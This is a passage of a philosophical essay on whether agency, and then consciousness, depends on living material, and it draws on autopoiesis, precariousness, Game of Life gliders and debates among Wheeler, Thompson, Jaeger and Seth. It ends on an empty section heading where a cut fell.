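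The two scientists who disagree about the silicon sheet can look for closure. They don't know whether the sheet makes the structures it uses to collect minerals for its repairs and to detect the slope it avoids. If it does, it may be an agent by the 2009 definition. If those structures are left over from a geological accident and the sheet cannot replace them, its case is more like the candle's. Footage taken from a distance can't settle this, so someone will have to collect a sample.

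### A glider in the Game of Life

The sheet has some chemistry, but the cognitive scientist Randall Beer applied these ideas to a moving pattern in the Game of Life, which has none. The game, which the mathematician John Conway invented, takes place on a grid of squares that are each live or dead. At every step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead square becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live.

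A *glider* is a group of five live squares:

```
. X .        . . .
. . X        X . X
X X X   →    . X X
. . .        . X .
```

In the step shown, three of the glider's squares stay live, two die and two others become live. After four steps the glider has its original shape again, one square further down and one to the right. After eight steps it occupies none of the squares it started on.

The distinction between organization and structure fits the glider well. Its squares keep changing, while the relations that make it a glider recur every four steps. It also has something like closure, because the live and dead squares at each step determine which squares will be live at the next, and the right arrangement of dead squares around the live ones stops the pattern from spreading. Part of the theory of autopoiesis therefore needs no chemistry. According to Baltieri and colleagues, Beer gave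 a precise mathematical account of some of its features in 2004, which starts with gliders and applies to systems in general.

But the glider is not adaptive. If a block of live squares lies in its path, the glider will not slow down or turn, and the collision may destroy it. If it passes safely through a crowded part of the grid, that is because of where it happened to be, which is the kind of lucky survival that Di Paolo thinks bare autopoiesis allows. The glider may count as an individual under the 2009 conditions, but it does not change how it interacts with the grid or regulate anything by a norm.

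How much the glider does depends on what we count as an action. In a later analysis, Beer was willing to count whatever allows an entity to continue, and a glider continues from one step to the next. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) requires more than continuation. This seems right, since a stone also continues from one moment to the next.

The glider fails these tests because it cannot notice or avoid anything, and a chemical pattern that behaved the same way would fail them too. A much larger pattern in the same game might detect a block and steer round it, since people have built working computers out of gliders. Its organization would then meet the adaptivity requirement. Di Paolo would still object, on grounds of precariousness, that the pattern does not have to keep the rules of the game going.

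### Four conditions and how to separate them

In *A Matter of Time*, published in June 2026, López-Díaz and Gershenson try to identify the parts of a cell's organization that agency depends on. They begin with a diagram of a whole cell and remove relations from it one at a time.

The starting diagram comes from the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, who divided a cell's self-making into *fabrication*, which produces components, and *assembly*, which puts them together into working parts. Its letters stand for components and its arrows for processes that turn one thing into another or make another process possible. The arrows show what depends on what. They are not a map of where things are in the cell. To this diagram López-Díaz and Gershenson add a line for the cell's dealings with its surroundings:

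external signals → internal signals → responses

In the bacterium, this line runs from sugar outside the cell, through a change in certain proteins inside it, to the motors that turn its tail-like flagella. The cell must make the machinery for both arrows. López-Díaz and Gershenson also give every process its own time lag, so the diagram shows how the cell's current state affects what it can do later.

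If we remove the line for signals and responses, the remaining system makes and maintains itself but can't respond to its surroundings. On this account, it is autonomous but not an agent. If we then remove the separate instructions that genes provide, the system can still maintain itself but can't revise its own design as freely. Further cuts leave first small loops that maintain themselves, then systems that don't maintain themselves but whose past still affects their future, and finally a single reaction that turns A into B.

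The result is a *partial order*, in which one diagram ranks above another only if it has all the other's relations and at least one more. Some diagrams therefore cannot be ranked against each other. For example, a system with memory but no closure is neither above nor below one with closure but no memory. López-Díaz and Gershenson insist that the order is not a sequence evolution had to follow.

They use these diagrams to separate four conditions that other theorists often run together.

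| Condition | What it requires | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system maintains the constraints it needs, while taking in matter and energy | A flame or whirlpool, whose order depends on constraints it does not make |
| Goal-directedness | Its organization steers it towards states in which it can survive | A machine whose user chose its goal |
| Agency | It changes its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation, using structures that it makes and maintains | A regulator that corrects errors with fixed sensors and a fixed target |
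| Open-endedness | It can change what it is able to sense, do or need | A system that only adjusts settings within a fixed repertoire |

A bacterium "anticipates" in this sense when its record of how much sugar there was a few seconds ago influences where it swims, so that it moves towards food before it starves. It doesn't have to picture the future. Open-endedness requires far more. A single bacterium has a more or less fixed set of receptors, though its descendants may evolve a receptor for a chemical that none of their ancestors could detect.

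López-Díaz and Gershenson group the 2009 definition with theories that equate agency with robust goal-directedness, so they also apply their objection about flames and thermostats to it. The objection does not fit that definition very well, because Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to produce its own individuality and norms, and so can also exclude the flame and the thermostat. The two accounts differ instead over anticipation. A cell that pumped out salt as soon as the salt began to harm it might satisfy the 2009 definition, but López-Díaz and Gershenson would ask whether it could prepare for salt that had not yet arrived.

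They call organizational closure "substrate-neutral" and say that a synthetic, nonliving system could be an agent if it had comparable closure, norms and anticipation. This neutrality is a matter of wording, and they accept that we cannot learn from a closure diagram alone how a particular system realizes closure, a point they credit to the philosopher and theoretical biologist James DiFrisco. They also think we do not yet know how to build machines that maintain themselves as organisms do.

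### Does the concept explain anything?

In *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (2025), DiFrisco and Richard Gawne make a more serious complaint about biologists who say that all organisms are agents, even those without nervous systems. Some of these biologists are said to hold that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. DiFrisco and Gawne consider this view theoretically unsound and say that current biology doesn't support it. DiFrisco also told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept traditionally used for human behaviour. He thinks extending it to all of life risks crediting every organism with a hidden kind of self-awareness.

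The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, agrees that such bold claims would need strong evidence, but he thinks DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism is too broad. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't make such claims. They hold that mechanisms remain necessary to any explanation, and that agency adds no extra force to them. For them, agency consists in how the mechanisms maintain one another.

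They answer the charge that there is no research programme by proposing measurements. One of them concerns what they call interpreters, which are parts that link a signal to its effect, as a receptor links sugar to swimming. An investigator lists the interpreters a system needs and gives each a weight according to how much the system's survival depends on it. Then

closure index = weight of the working interpreters the system maintains itself ÷ weight of all its interpreters.

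Suppose a bacterium has three interpreters with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If it maintains all three, its index is 1. If an experimenter has to keep supplying the third, the index falls to 0.8. A thermostat has an index of 0, because it maintains none of its parts. These figures are invented, and López-Díaz and Gershenson don't report any real ones.

A second measurement, meant to detect anticipation, has two parts: how much better we can predict a system's future survival if we know its internal state as well as its present surroundings, and how much worse the system acts when we disrupt that internal state. The slime mould *Physarum*, for example, is a single cell that coordinates its movements without a nervous system, apparently with the help of regular rises and falls in calcium. If researchers disturbed the calcium and the mould stopped moving sensibly, even though the chemical trail to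 its food was still there, they would have evidence that an internal process was guiding it. They would also need a comparison in which they did equal damage without affecting the calcium, to check whether general damage explained the change.

The theory also makes predictions that could be wrong. Chemists have made synthetic polymer bubbles that grow and reproduce, but López-Díaz and Gershenson expect them to score low on both measures, because reproducing isn't the same as anticipating. They say that if the bubbles scored as high as agents should, the measures would be too permissive.

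This answers the charge that claims about agency can't be tested, although so far the tests are only planned. It doesn't fully answer DiFrisco and Gawne, because a physiologist could measure how a slime mould's calcium affects its movements and publish the result without using the word "agency". Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, makes explanatory indispensability one of two requirements for an adequate account of agency, so a concept that biologists could drop without loss would fail it. López-Díaz and Gershenson would have to find a fact about organisms that biologists miss when they study each mechanism separately, and it most likely lies in how the mechanisms keep each other going.

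That failure would matter less to someone deciding whether the silicon sheet is an agent. The two scientists need a criterion they can apply to the sheet, and a criterion can be clear and testable even if evolutionary biologists have no use for it. But anyone who applies it still has to decide where the sheet ends, how long to watch it and how much weight to give each of its parts. López-Díaz and Gershenson admit this, and recommend repeating the analysis with different reasonable choices to see whether the answer changes.

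## Whether agency needs a body that must keep rebuilding itself

Many enactivists think that self-maintenance makes a system an agent only if the system would fall apart without it. A bacterium has to keep working to exist, and they think this is why sugar is good for it. A thermostat will still be on the wall next year even if nobody switches it on, so nothing is good or bad for it. If they are right, a theory of agency cannot ignore material altogether, because an agent has to consist of something that decays.

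### Jonas and Di Paolo on perishable things

The idea comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who developed it in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He started from metabolism, the chemistry by which an organism breaks down food and builds its own parts. An organism constantly replaces its matter, so we cannot identify it with the matter it contains at any one moment. In that sense, unlike a stone, it is free of its material, but it also has to keep finding new matter or die. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom".

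Suppose a bacterium contains 1,000 molecules of an enzyme. Every hour it loses a tenth of them and makes 100 new ones, so the number stays the same. If it stops making them, it has 900 after one hour, 810 after two and fewer than 500 after seven. If it needs this enzyme to make its other parts, those parts will run out too.

Di Paolo calls this condition *precariousness*. The processes in a precarious system would run down if the organization they form stopped supporting them, even if nothing else about their physical situation changed. A warm, wet bacterium, for example, would soon decompose if its chemistry stopped. A china cup breaks easily but isn't precarious, because it can sit on a shelf for centuries without doing anything to preserve itself.

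The argument that agents must be precarious has three premises:

1. An agent acts by norms of its own.
2. A norm is a system's own only if it matters to the system whether it meets the norm.
3. Nothing matters to a system unless the system would perish without its own activity.
4. So every agent is precarious.

Premise 3 is the controversial one. Froese defends something close to it in *La vida es preciosa por ser precaria* ("Life is precious because it is precarious"), arguing that life matters to an individual because the individual must constantly create the conditions of its own existence. In a note to *Extended Life*, Di Paolo says that without precarious conditions there would be no life, only "indifferent permanence". He adds that enactivism departs most clearly from functionalism here, because it appeals to "an aspect of materiality which is inescapable".

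Suppose a woman swallows a pill that makes her body indestructible, so that she no longer needs to eat or breathe. She would presumably still want to see her daughter, and would cross town to do it. If so, things can matter to someone who is in no danger of dying.

An enactivist could reply that the woman acquired her concerns while she was still mortal. That may be true, but it would mean that an agent can stop being precarious and remain an agent. The enactivist would then have to explain why concerns can persist without the risk of death but cannot arise without it.

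Di Paolo's own work suggests a better reply. Following Jonas, he thinks survival is not the only standard in an animal's life, since an animal strives to keep perceiving and feeling as well as metabolizing. He also treats habits as self-sustaining, and the woman's attachment to her daughter might fade if she never acted on it. Her attachment would then be precarious even though her body is not. This saves a version of premise 3, but that version no longer requires a perishable body, because a pattern of habits could also fade in a steel robot.

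It is also unclear how precariousness, the danger of perishing, could guide what an organism does. *Strange (mental) machines* (Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, 2025) asks how a simple organism evaluates its own condition. If each evaluation is a change in the organism that must itself be evaluated, the evaluations never end. If a blind mechanism does the evaluating, the paper asks whether we can still speak of a mind. An enactivist can accept the blind mechanism and say that it explains how the bacterium gets to the sugar, while precariousness explains why getting there is a success. This seems right, but it means that someone who only wants to explain how agents steer can leave precariousness out.

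### Wheeler's argument against Thompson

The philosopher Evan Thompson gave the fullest statement of enactivism about life and mind in his book *Mind in Life* (2007). In a response to the book, Wheeler (2011), in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?*, argues that the material part of autopoiesis does nothing to explain cognition. His argument uses claims that Thompson accepts:

1. Cognition is sense-making, which requires autonomy and adaptivity and nothing else.
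2. Autopoiesis is autonomy plus materiality: an autopoietic system exists as a physical unit and makes its own physical boundary.
3. Nervous systems and insect colonies are autonomous but not autopoietic.
4. So a system can be autonomous without this kind of materiality.
5. Adaptivity only modifies how an autonomous system behaves, so it doesn't require this materiality either.
6. So the materiality contributes nothing to the account of cognition.

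In premise 3, Thompson means that a cell makes its own membrane, whereas an ant colony's boundary is social and territorial. He doesn't deny that the colony consists of matter. He could reject the premise and say that only autopoietic systems are autonomous. But then a nervous system would not be autonomous and, by premise 1, could not be a basis for cognition, which no enactivist would accept.

Wheeler's argument about cognition also applies to agency. Thompson says agency requires autonomy, and the 2009 definition of an agent requires an autonomous organization but not autopoiesis.

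In one passage, Thompson says that the most basic agency requires macromolecules (large molecules such as proteins) with an autopoietic organization. Wheeler considers reading this as a claim about only the simplest agents, so that bacteria would need autopoiesis but creatures with nervous systems no longer would. He replies that if evolution could later dispense with the materiality, it is hard to see what it explains even in bacteria. Similarly, the first boats were probably wooden, but that doesn't explain how boats float.

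Another possible defence is that an agent may have a boundary that isn't physical, as long as something at its centre is autopoietic. A nervous system would qualify because it consists of living cells. Wheeler asks us to imagine organisms whose smallest building blocks are autonomous but not autopoietic. These blocks would still produce themselves as units and could regulate what they do. He sees no reason why cognition could not develop from them just as well.

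The only remaining role for autopoiesis is to explain why an organism's purposes are its own. Thompson follows Immanuel Kant's idea that the parts of an organism produce one another. Wheeler suggests that these parts need not be physical, and that an animal's position in a dominance hierarchy could be one. Each animal's rank depends on the ranks of the others and helps to determine them. If positions like this count, any autonomous system has purposes of its own, whether or not it is autopoietic.

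If they don't count, Wheeler's imagined robot is a problem for Thompson. The robot is autonomous and adaptive but has no autopoietic parts. By premise 1 it thinks, yet all its purposes come from somebody else. The problem is worse if a person and a device together form one thinking system, since part of the system would then have its own purposes and part would have purposes that came from somebody else. Enactivists hold that purposes belong to a system as a whole, so they can hardly divide them between its parts.

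The robot also shows why it matters which connection between life and mind someone claims. *Life-mind continuity* (Oest, 2024) separates the claim that the same things are alive and have minds from the claim that life and mind involve the same properties. The robot would organize itself much as living things do without being alive.

### Whether precariousness answers Wheeler

Wheeler's terms "implementational" and "vital" materiality help distinguish two ways that material can matter to a theory. Materiality is implementational if the material only has to carry an organization that other materials could also carry. It is vital if the material contributes something that a description of the organization leaves out. For example, a doctor can write a prescription in ink or type it on a screen, but the pill has to contain the drug. Functionalists accept that minds need implementational materiality,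 since anything that plays a causal role must be made of something. To reject functionalism, an enactivist has to argue that minds need vital materiality.

Enactivists can challenge Wheeler's premise 2, which treats materiality as something autopoiesis adds to autonomy. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) define an autonomous system as a closed and precarious network. On this definition, autonomy already involves matter that decays. A nervous system or an ant colony doesn't make a membrane, but neurons and ants die, and the patterns they form would disappear if their activity stopped. Wheeler has shown that an autonomous system can lack the kind of materiality involved in making a membrane, but not that it can lack materiality altogether.

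This is a good answer to the argument as Wheeler stated it. It also makes enactivism more neutral about material than it first appears, since precariousness doesn't require carbon, membranes or even cells.

A functionalist may then argue that precariousness is itself a functional property, since "disappears unless something renews it" describes what a part does under certain conditions, and functionalists define things by what they do. Di Paolo anticipates this argument. He says that precariousness is the impermanence of whatever properties the system relies on, rather than a further property that a part might have. An engineer who builds a machine to carry out some function counts on its material to last long enough. In a precarious system, the material that carries out the processes also tends to end them, so the form of the organization depends on the kind of decay it must counteract.

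Di Paolo illustrates the difference with Bittorio, a ring of simple computing cells that Varela and his co-authors described in 1991. Each cell changes its state according to a fixed rule, and some patterns on the ring sustain themselves. But the patterns do nothing to sustain the rule, which would go on operating without them. He concludes that the patterns are not precarious in the way life is.

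The trouble with this argument is that bacteria don't sustain the laws of physics or chemistry either. If the rules of a simulated world correspond to those laws, then not sustaining them counts no more against a pattern in that world than against a bacterium. Di Paolo can answer that the rules correspond to something like the action of enzymes, which a bacterium does have to sustain. Which comparison is better depends on what we count as part of the system and what as part of its world.

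In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) examine this problem using the glider from the Game of Life. They distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and characterize each by what a modeller builds into the system and what emerges as it runs. Only what emerges can disintegrate for lack of maintenance. In the ordinary game, for example, the grid and its rules are built in, while the glider's shape emerges and a collision can destroy it. So a simulated pattern can be fragile in some respects and not in others. An enactivist who denies that any such pattern could be an agent needs to say which kind of fragility agency requires, and why.

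Thompson (2011) also thinks that describing life by its organizational pattern is too abstract until we connect the description with experiments and with the experience of living beings. This is sensible advice for studying organisms, but an experimenter who follows it will learn many facts about bacteria and still have to decide which ones their agency depends on.

### Simulation and realization

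In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of autopoiesis. It has a grid with three kinds of particle: raw particles, a catalyst and links. The catalyst turns pairs of raw particles into links, which join into chains and occasionally decay back into raw particles. The chains let raw particles through but not the catalyst. If a chain closes around the catalyst, new links form inside the chain, and one of these new links can drift into the gap when a link in the chain decays.

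The model has the circularity of a cell, because the chain keeps the catalyst in place and the catalyst supplies the links that repair the chain. The chain also constantly needs repair. The model therefore seems both autopoietic and precarious when described only by the relations between its particles.

But no chain holds anything together inside the computer. In a 1989 paper, the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee distinguished a simulation of life from a realization of it. A simulation represents an organism in symbols, while a realization is a physical system that does what the organism does. In Pattee's view, making a simulation more accurate doesn't turn it into a realization, just as making a weather forecast more accurate doesn't produce rain.

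A running program is nonetheless a physical process. Ordinary computer memory stores each 0 or 1 as an electric charge that leaks away in a fraction of a second, so circuits keep restoring it. However, these circuits restore whatever data the memory holds, whether it records a broken chain or a whole one. The simulated catalyst contributes nothing to this work, so the simulated cell does not maintain the physical process that realizes it.

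In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist and philosopher Jaeger (2023) accepts that programs can imitate self-production and that some can even rewrite their own rules. He thinks these programs still leave something out, partly because the biologist Robert Rosen and others argued mathematically that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete. Even if that argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the missing part is what makes the organism an agent. For example, a simulation of a bacterium might leave out something about how it could evolve but include everything about how it finds food.

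How much Pattee's distinction between simulation and realization matters for agency depends on whether agency is medium independent, like addition, or depends on its material, like digestion. A program that simulates a chess player's reasoning can really beat you at chess, but the 1974 model only depicts repairs. The distinction can't settle whether acting is more like playing chess or more like making repairs.

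Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, faced a similar question about life in her paper *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999). She distinguished three senses of "metabolism":

- In the weakest sense, a system metabolizes if it needs energy to exist. Simulated creatures qualify, because the computer that runs them uses electricity.
- In a stronger sense, it must have an energy supply of its own and budget it among different activities. A robot that returns to its charger before its battery runs out might qualify, but a simulated creature would not.
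- In the strongest sense, it must use its energy to build and maintain its own body, through exchanges of some complexity. Boden took this to exclude robots without biochemistry as well as simulations.

A neutral theorist can accept that agency requires metabolism in the strongest sense and still question Boden's conclusion about robots. Metabolism in this sense means building your own body from an energy budget, which can be described without reference to biochemistry. To exclude every robot, we would also need to know that only biochemistry can do this.

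The choice between the senses also matters for premise 3 of the precariousness argument. The robot with a battery will stop moving if it fails to reach its charger, so it has something to lose in the second sense. But its body will stay intact until somebody recharges it. An enactivist will say that the robot was never in danger, while a more liberal theorist may count losing the ability to act as a danger.

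### Inert parts, living bodies and algorithms

Álvaro Moreno and Arantza Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in natural and artificial systems*, gave one reason for doubting that robots could be agents. When a bacterium moves and when it builds itself, these are aspects of the same chemical activity, since both use materials and energy from its metabolism. In an ordinary robot they are separate, because the motor turns the wheels but does not help make the robot. Stapleton and Froese (2016), in *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment*, cite this work to support their claim that an agent cannot have inert components, although robots usually do.

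This requirement excludes nearly every robot built so far. It doesn't exclude a robot whose parts react, wear out and help to make one another, and no chemical element is inert under all conditions. It is also unclear whether everything an agent uses must be active in this way. Hair and tooth enamel, for example, have almost no chemical activity, but animals still use their teeth to bite.

Large animals also separate movement from self-construction to some extent. Stapleton and Froese themselves say that electrical activity in the nervous system frees an animal's regulation from many metabolic constraints. The nervous system still depends on metabolism for energy and repair. But if partial separation makes more kinds of action possible, a defender of the restriction has to explain why complete separation would make action impossible.

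Stapleton and Froese propose a restriction that sounds stronger, that every genuine agent has a biological body. A robotic vacuum cleaner moves around and changes its surroundings, but they think that if this makes it an agent, a thermostat is one too, and the concept becomes useless. They say the vacuum cleaner behaves only as if it had needs, while an organism's needs are essential to its continued existence. They add that an ordinary robot fails the 2009 condition of individuality, because we decide where its boundaries are.

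They deny that this is chauvinistic. In their view, an artificial system that produced and maintained itself could be an agent even if it were not made of typical organic materials, but they would call it an artificial biological system. So "biological" here describes how a system keeps itself going and rules out no particular material. If the silicon sheet meets their conditions, they should call it a biological agent, which would surprise the sceptic who wanted cells and proteins.

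Stapleton and Froese add that an agent's values depend on its particular embodiment and disappear if we abstract the system from the physical basis it creates and maintains. The first point is plausible. Sugar is good for a bacterium because of the bacterium's chemistry, and warm vents may be good for the sheet because of its own chemistry. But this suggests that different materials give rise to different values, not that only some materials can give rise to values at all.

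Stapleton's position supports this reply. She favours what she calls "nanofunctionalism", the view that the level that matters for understanding natural minds is very close to the physical details and sometimes overlaps with them. The details matter because of the roles they play. On this view, very few materials could realize a mind exactly like ours, for the reasons Cao gives, but anything that plays some suitable set of roles in its own way could still be an agent.

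Jaeger argues against calling algorithms agents. He agrees with the other writers sympathetic to enactivism that living things differ from other things in their organization, not their composition, and he gives three reasons why algorithms have the wrong organization for agency.

Jaeger's first argument is that an organism makes itself, so it has a goal that nobody gave it, to stay alive. A programmer or user sets an algorithm's goals, however indirectly, so the algorithm only acts on someone else's behalf. But a shepherd can breed and train a dog to herd sheep on his behalf, and the dog is still an agent. Jaeger could answer that the dog has other goals that nobody gave it. The question is then again whether an agent must have its own survival at stake, and knowing where its other goals came from doesn't settle that.

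He also points out that we can store an algorithm, erase it and reload it repeatedly without affecting how well it works. This separates algorithms from dogs more clearly than from tardigrades, tiny animals that can dry out, stop almost all their chemistry for years and revive in a drop of water. A tardigrade isn't acting while it is dry, but nobody concludes that it doesn't act after it revives.

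Jaeger's second reason is that a cell's machinery and instructions produce each other, while a computer's do not. Engineers design computers so that the same machine can run almost any program, and the program does nothing to build the machine. In a cell, enzymes read the genes, and the cell makes those enzymes by reading its genes. The enzymes also have to fold into the right shape, which depends on conditions that the whole cell maintains and that no gene specifies. This is a strong argument that a program on an ordinary computer is not autonomous in the enactive sense. But it is an argument about how we design computers. According to Jaeger, an autonomous algorithm would have to generate its own hardware to suit its own goals, using far more adaptable materials than engineers now have.

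The third reason is that algorithms operate in a "small world", where programmers have already defined every problem and every relevant fact. An organism faces a "large world" of scarce and misleading information, and has to work out what is relevant before it can solve a problem. This contrast is hard to sustain for simple organisms. A bacterium's receptors determine which chemicals it can detect, and Jaeger himself says that evolution produced the mechanisms it uses to tell food from poison. If a bacterium can be an agent even though evolution determined what is relevant to it, we need some other reason to deny that a robot can be an agent when an engineer has determined what is relevant to it.

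Jaeger wrote when language models were the newest systems, and he predicted that algorithms would not match the general intelligence of living things. The argument about agency doesn't depend on that prediction, because a program could outperform people at every task and still do nothing to maintain itself.

### Four demands

Someone who says that an agent needs a body may mean that it needs certain elements, a certain chemistry, parts that decay and that the agent renews, or just some physical implementation. We can test whether each requirement is chauvinistic by removing it from the account of agency and checking whether the account still explains as much.

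The requirement that agents be made of certain chemical elements is unjustified. Once we have said what a bacterium's molecules do, we can explain how it regulates itself and why sugar is good for it without mentioning that its atoms are carbon. None of the enactivists discussed here claims that agency requires carbon.

The requirement that an agent be physically implemented is easy to justify, because an agent has to affect something. A program printed on paper and left in a drawer changes nothing, even if it would play excellent chess on a computer. But this requirement excludes very little. A running simulation is a physical process and so meets it, so anyone who thinks that no simulation could be an agent needs a stronger requirement.

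A demand for a certain chemistry is harder to judge. A theorist might require large molecules that fold into shapes and speed up one another's production. This chemistry helps to explain how a cell can replace thousands of kinds of parts while it goes on working. If no other process could do that, anything that renews itself as a cell does would need this chemistry. But the evidence so far is that engineers have not found a substitute, which is a reason to doubt that anyone will soon build a self-renewing agent without it. It would still be chauvinistic to exclude by definition a system that renewed itself by other means, unless the theorist could show that no other means are possible.

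Only a theory that sets out to explain why some outcomes are good for an agent, rather than how the agent steers, needs to require that the agent renew its own decaying parts. Even that explanation works less well for the indestructible woman who crosses town to see her daughter. So there is a good case that precariousness explains where the most basic norms come from, but a weaker case that every agent must be precarious.

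To test whether the silicon sheet meets this demand, the scientists could keep a piece of it warm without giving it minerals. If the piece crumbles as its reactions run down, the sheet has been rebuilding itself all along. If the piece stays unchanged for years, an enactivist will say that the sheet was never an agent.

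## Whether neutrality about agency extends to consciousness and moral status

Suppose a piece of the silicon sheet crumbles when the scientists deprive it of minerals, and the sheet goes on to meet every condition for agency described so far. The scientists could then explain how the sheet steers and mends itself and still not know whether it is conscious, that is, whether it feels anything, such as pain when gravel tears it.

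A philosopher can allow many materials to realize agency and still hold that only living things feel. One argument for neutrality about agency is that organization explains what a system does, so a definition of agency can leave out the material. But feeling isn't obviously something a system does, so the argument needs an extra premise before it applies to consciousness. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that basic agency doesn't require consciousness, because a bacterium heads for nutrients and avoids harmful substances without conscious awareness. They add that future artificial systems might also act without feeling anything.

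In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence. He thinks a good enough simulation of intelligence may really be intelligent, because intelligence is mostly a matter of what a system can do. A computer that plays chess, for example, is really playing chess. But he doesn't think a simulation of consciousness has to be conscious.

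### Four combinations

Theorists can be neutral or restrictive about agency, and neutral or restrictive about consciousness. "Restrictive" here means requiring a system to be alive, or to produce itself as living things do, but not necessarily to be made of carbon.

- **Neutral about both.** Pober and Schwitzgebel are close to this position. They call a being behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, whatever is inside it, and they argue that such beings are probably conscious in more than one substrate.
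- **Neutral about agency, restrictive about consciousness.** Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, put the probability that an AI is conscious at about zero, but say that a non-biological superintelligence would be "a powerful agent". They don't hold this position consistently, because elsewhere they call an AI's pursuit of goals only a simulation of agency.
- **Restrictive about both.** Seth leans this way. He argues that only living systems are conscious, and suggests that artificial systems may have only a weak form of agency that depends on an observer, because their goals come from outside.
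- **Restrictive about agency, neutral about consciousness.** This combination has no obvious champion, but it is consistent. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the parts of a physical system affect one another, regardless of what they are made of. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), points out that Tononi's view grants some consciousness even to simple switching devices. Someone who accepted it and also thought that agents need biological bodies would believe that a switch can feel something but never act.

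### Simulated storms

The philosopher John Searle introduced the name "biological naturalism". As Seth describes it, Searle's original view was that conscious states are higher-level properties of the brain's biology, and that we cannot reduce them to the lower-level processes they depend on. Searle argued that a program simulating these processes need not be conscious, just as a computer simulating a storm doesn't get wet.

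The comparison, like Pattee's distinction between simulation and realization, leaves open whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition. Seth says that we can be sure a simulation of something produces the real thing only if computation is sufficient for that thing. The two sides disagree about whether computation is sufficient for consciousness.

One objection is that the simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth correctly replies that this assumes computation is enough for experience. But using the storm to show that the simulated person feels nothing assumes that computation is not enough.

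In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block distinguishes a causal role from its realizer, the mechanism that carries it out. He objects that people who expect computers to be conscious assume the right role is enough and overlook the possibility that the biological realizer matters too.

In people, the roles and the biological realizers always occur together, so we can't tell from our own case which of them feeling depends on. The choice affects machines and simple animals in opposite ways, because a machine that talks and plans may share more of our roles than a shrimp does, while the shrimp shares more of our realizers. According to Pober and Schwitzgebel, Block thinks we have good enough reason to call a nonhuman conscious only if it resembles us at the right level of functional or biological detail. This rule is cautious, but it guarantees that we would overlook any consciousness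 very unlike our own.

### Metabolism and feeling

Godfrey-Smith tries to explain what biology contributes, starting with the scale at which metabolism occurs. Inside a cell, water molecules hit each large molecule trillions of times a second, so everything moves about without the cell having to push it. The parts of the cell work by nudging this random motion in useful directions.

Godfrey-Smith uses this to answer an argument by Leibniz, who imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as big as a mill. Leibniz said we would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that the inside of a cell is nothing like a mill, so our intuitions about cogs and levers are a poor guide to what living matter can do.

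A cell also controls its own boundary and seeks some states while avoiding others. Godfrey-Smith thinks this gives even a bacterium a point of view in a richer sense than a digital camera has, although the camera also senses and computes. He doesn't conclude that bacteria feel, because he thinks feeling also requires a richer kind of sensing and acting, which at least some animals probably had by the Cambrian period, about 540 million years ago.

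He concludes that there is no reason to think AI systems of the kind philosophers usually imagine could have experiences relevantly like ours, though he doesn't rule out their having some experience. He reaches this conclusion as a functionalist, because he thinks such systems would not do everything a living brain does.

Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that this attempt to link metabolism with experience fails, largely because of the nature of metabolism and how it divides into modules. The link seems weakest at the last step, because if bacteria metabolize without feeling, and richer sensing and acting make the difference in animals, we need a further reason to think a robot with equally rich senses and actions would feel nothing.

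Seth's theory offers such a reason. He holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Predictions about the outside world mainly help us find out what is there, while predictions about the body mainly help the brain control it. For example, if your brain expects a certain blood pressure, it can make the prediction come true by adjusting your heart rate. Seth thinks that emotions feel good or bad because they are part of how the brain keeps the body alive.

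A robot could predict and control its battery level, and Seth accepts that robots might regulate themselves in a real, though non-biological, way. But he thinks that in an organism, regulation happens at every level. Each neuron also has to keep itself alive, and one study he cites suggests that some of the signals neurons send help protect the neurons from harmful chemicals that build up inside them. If so, there is no clear level at which the brain's program ends and its material begins.

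He concludes that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, but would not have to contain carbon. He doesn't claim that everything alive is conscious, and he admits that his case may be "wrong altogether". The easiest part to defend is his claim that we can understand human experience only if we remember that we are living things. Saying that only living things can have experiences is a much bigger step, because a theory can explain why our feelings concern survival without showing that all feelings must.

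### Self-production without a required chemistry

Bekkers and Ciaunica link the mind to self-production even more closely. They defend a form of idealism on which reality is experiential at bottom and matter is how it appears from outside. They compare reality to an ocean in which a stone is a ripple and a living subject is a whirlpool that keeps itself going. They argue that only self-producing systems can be subjects:

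1. A subject needs a boundary that separates it from everything else.
2. A boundary that nothing actively maintains will eventually dissolve.
3. Only autopoiesis can actively maintain such a boundary.
4. So every subject is autopoietic.

They think a computer fails this test because its parts come from a factory and we decide where it ends and the power grid begins. But they say their view is "not strictly a claim about chemistry", and they would accept a subject made of any material, as long as it produced its own parts and boundary.

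This avoids the charge that Bekkers and Ciaunica favour a particular material, but premise 2 is too weak to support the conclusion. A diamond can keep its edges far longer than any person lives, without upkeep. If a subject has to last only as long as a person, it is unclear why its boundary needs constant upkeep. They could answer that a diamond doesn't make its own edges, but then the argument would depend on where a boundary came from instead of how long it lasts.

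They also use "consciousness" in an unusual way, for the underlying process of being a living subject, which continues in dreamless sleep. In their sense, a patient under anaesthetic experiences the loss of a toe while feeling nothing. So a computer that lacked consciousness in this sense might still feel something. They reply that any such feeling would be so unlike ours that we would need a different word for it, but using a different word would not make the feeling less painful.

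### Two flavours of biological naturalism

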